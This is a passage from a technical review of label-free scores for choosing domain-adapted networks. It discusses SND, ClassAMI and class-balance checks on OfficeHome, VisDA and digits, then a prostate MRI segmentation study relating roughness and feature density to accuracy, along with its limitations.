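SND no longer came last, but it was only about a point better than source accuracy. Its failures were also hard to predict. With the adaptation method MPOT, it chose networks that averaged 46.9% on OfficeHome, compared with roughly 60% for a network without adaptation. Yet on VisDA it was the best label-free choice for MPOT. Salvador and colleagues found that SND with JUMBOT was the only label-free combination of selection and adaptation methods that worked reasonably well on both datasets.

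On average, a hundred labelled target images did much better than any label-free score. Salvador and colleagues therefore advise testing a selected network on a small labelled sample before using it.

The million-checkpoint comparison also supports combining source and target images. ClassAMI correlated negatively with accuracy when it used only target images, but strongly and positively when it also used source images. Good source clusters do not guarantee that a network classifies the target data correctly, but including them makes it harder for a network to score well through its target clusters alone.

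But even this version of ClassAMI sometimes chose adapted networks that were less accurate than the network without adaptation. In a test on handwritten digits, the unadapted network was 57.6% accurate. The networks ClassAMI chose from those adapted with BNM averaged 24.8%, although the best BNM runs reached 63.3%.

Class balance is the more direct check for collapse. The nuclear norm partly includes it, and Musgrave and colleagues found this norm the best score on DomainNet and on the digits, where source accuracy did poorly. SND could be corrected for class balance by adding the entropy of the predicted class shares, but by the approximation above, the sum is about log n for every confident network, so it can't be used to rank them.

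A balance check also requires some knowledge of which classes the target data should contain, as the photographs of blond men showed. In the partial adaptation tests on OfficeHome, the target data contained only 25 of the 65 source classes, so a network that predicted all 65 equally often would have been wrong most of the time.

### Medical images

Rajagopal, Madala and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Visualizing Generalization in UNets*, applied related geometric measures to 973 magnetic resonance scans of the prostate. Their networks mark the prostate in each scan, and they measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted region and the one a radiologist drew or approved. They trained a network with each of four loss functions for 32 epochs and kept a checkpoint after every epoch, which gave them 128 to compare.

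One of their label-free measures, roughness, is how poorly the inputs to each layer of the network separate into the clusters formed by that layer's outputs. When roughness is high, inputs that lie close together produce outputs in different clusters. This resembles a lack of smoothness, but it concerns the network's internal features instead of altered copies of a scan.

On the test scans, roughness had a Pearson correlation of −0.783 with overlap, so smoother networks tended to be more accurate. A second measure, based on how densely the training features surround the new ones, had a stronger correlation of −0.883. Rajagopal and colleagues had expected this measure to rise with accuracy and were surprised that it fell. A user without labels who relied on the expected direction would have ranked the checkpoints roughly backwards.

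The training and test scans came from the same collection, so the experiment did not test a move to a new hospital or scanner. All the checkpoints came from four training runs, and roughness and accuracy may both have changed as training progressed. The correlations do not control for epoch or accuracy on the training scans. None of the studies discussed here tested a neighbourhood score in a working clinical or industrial system.
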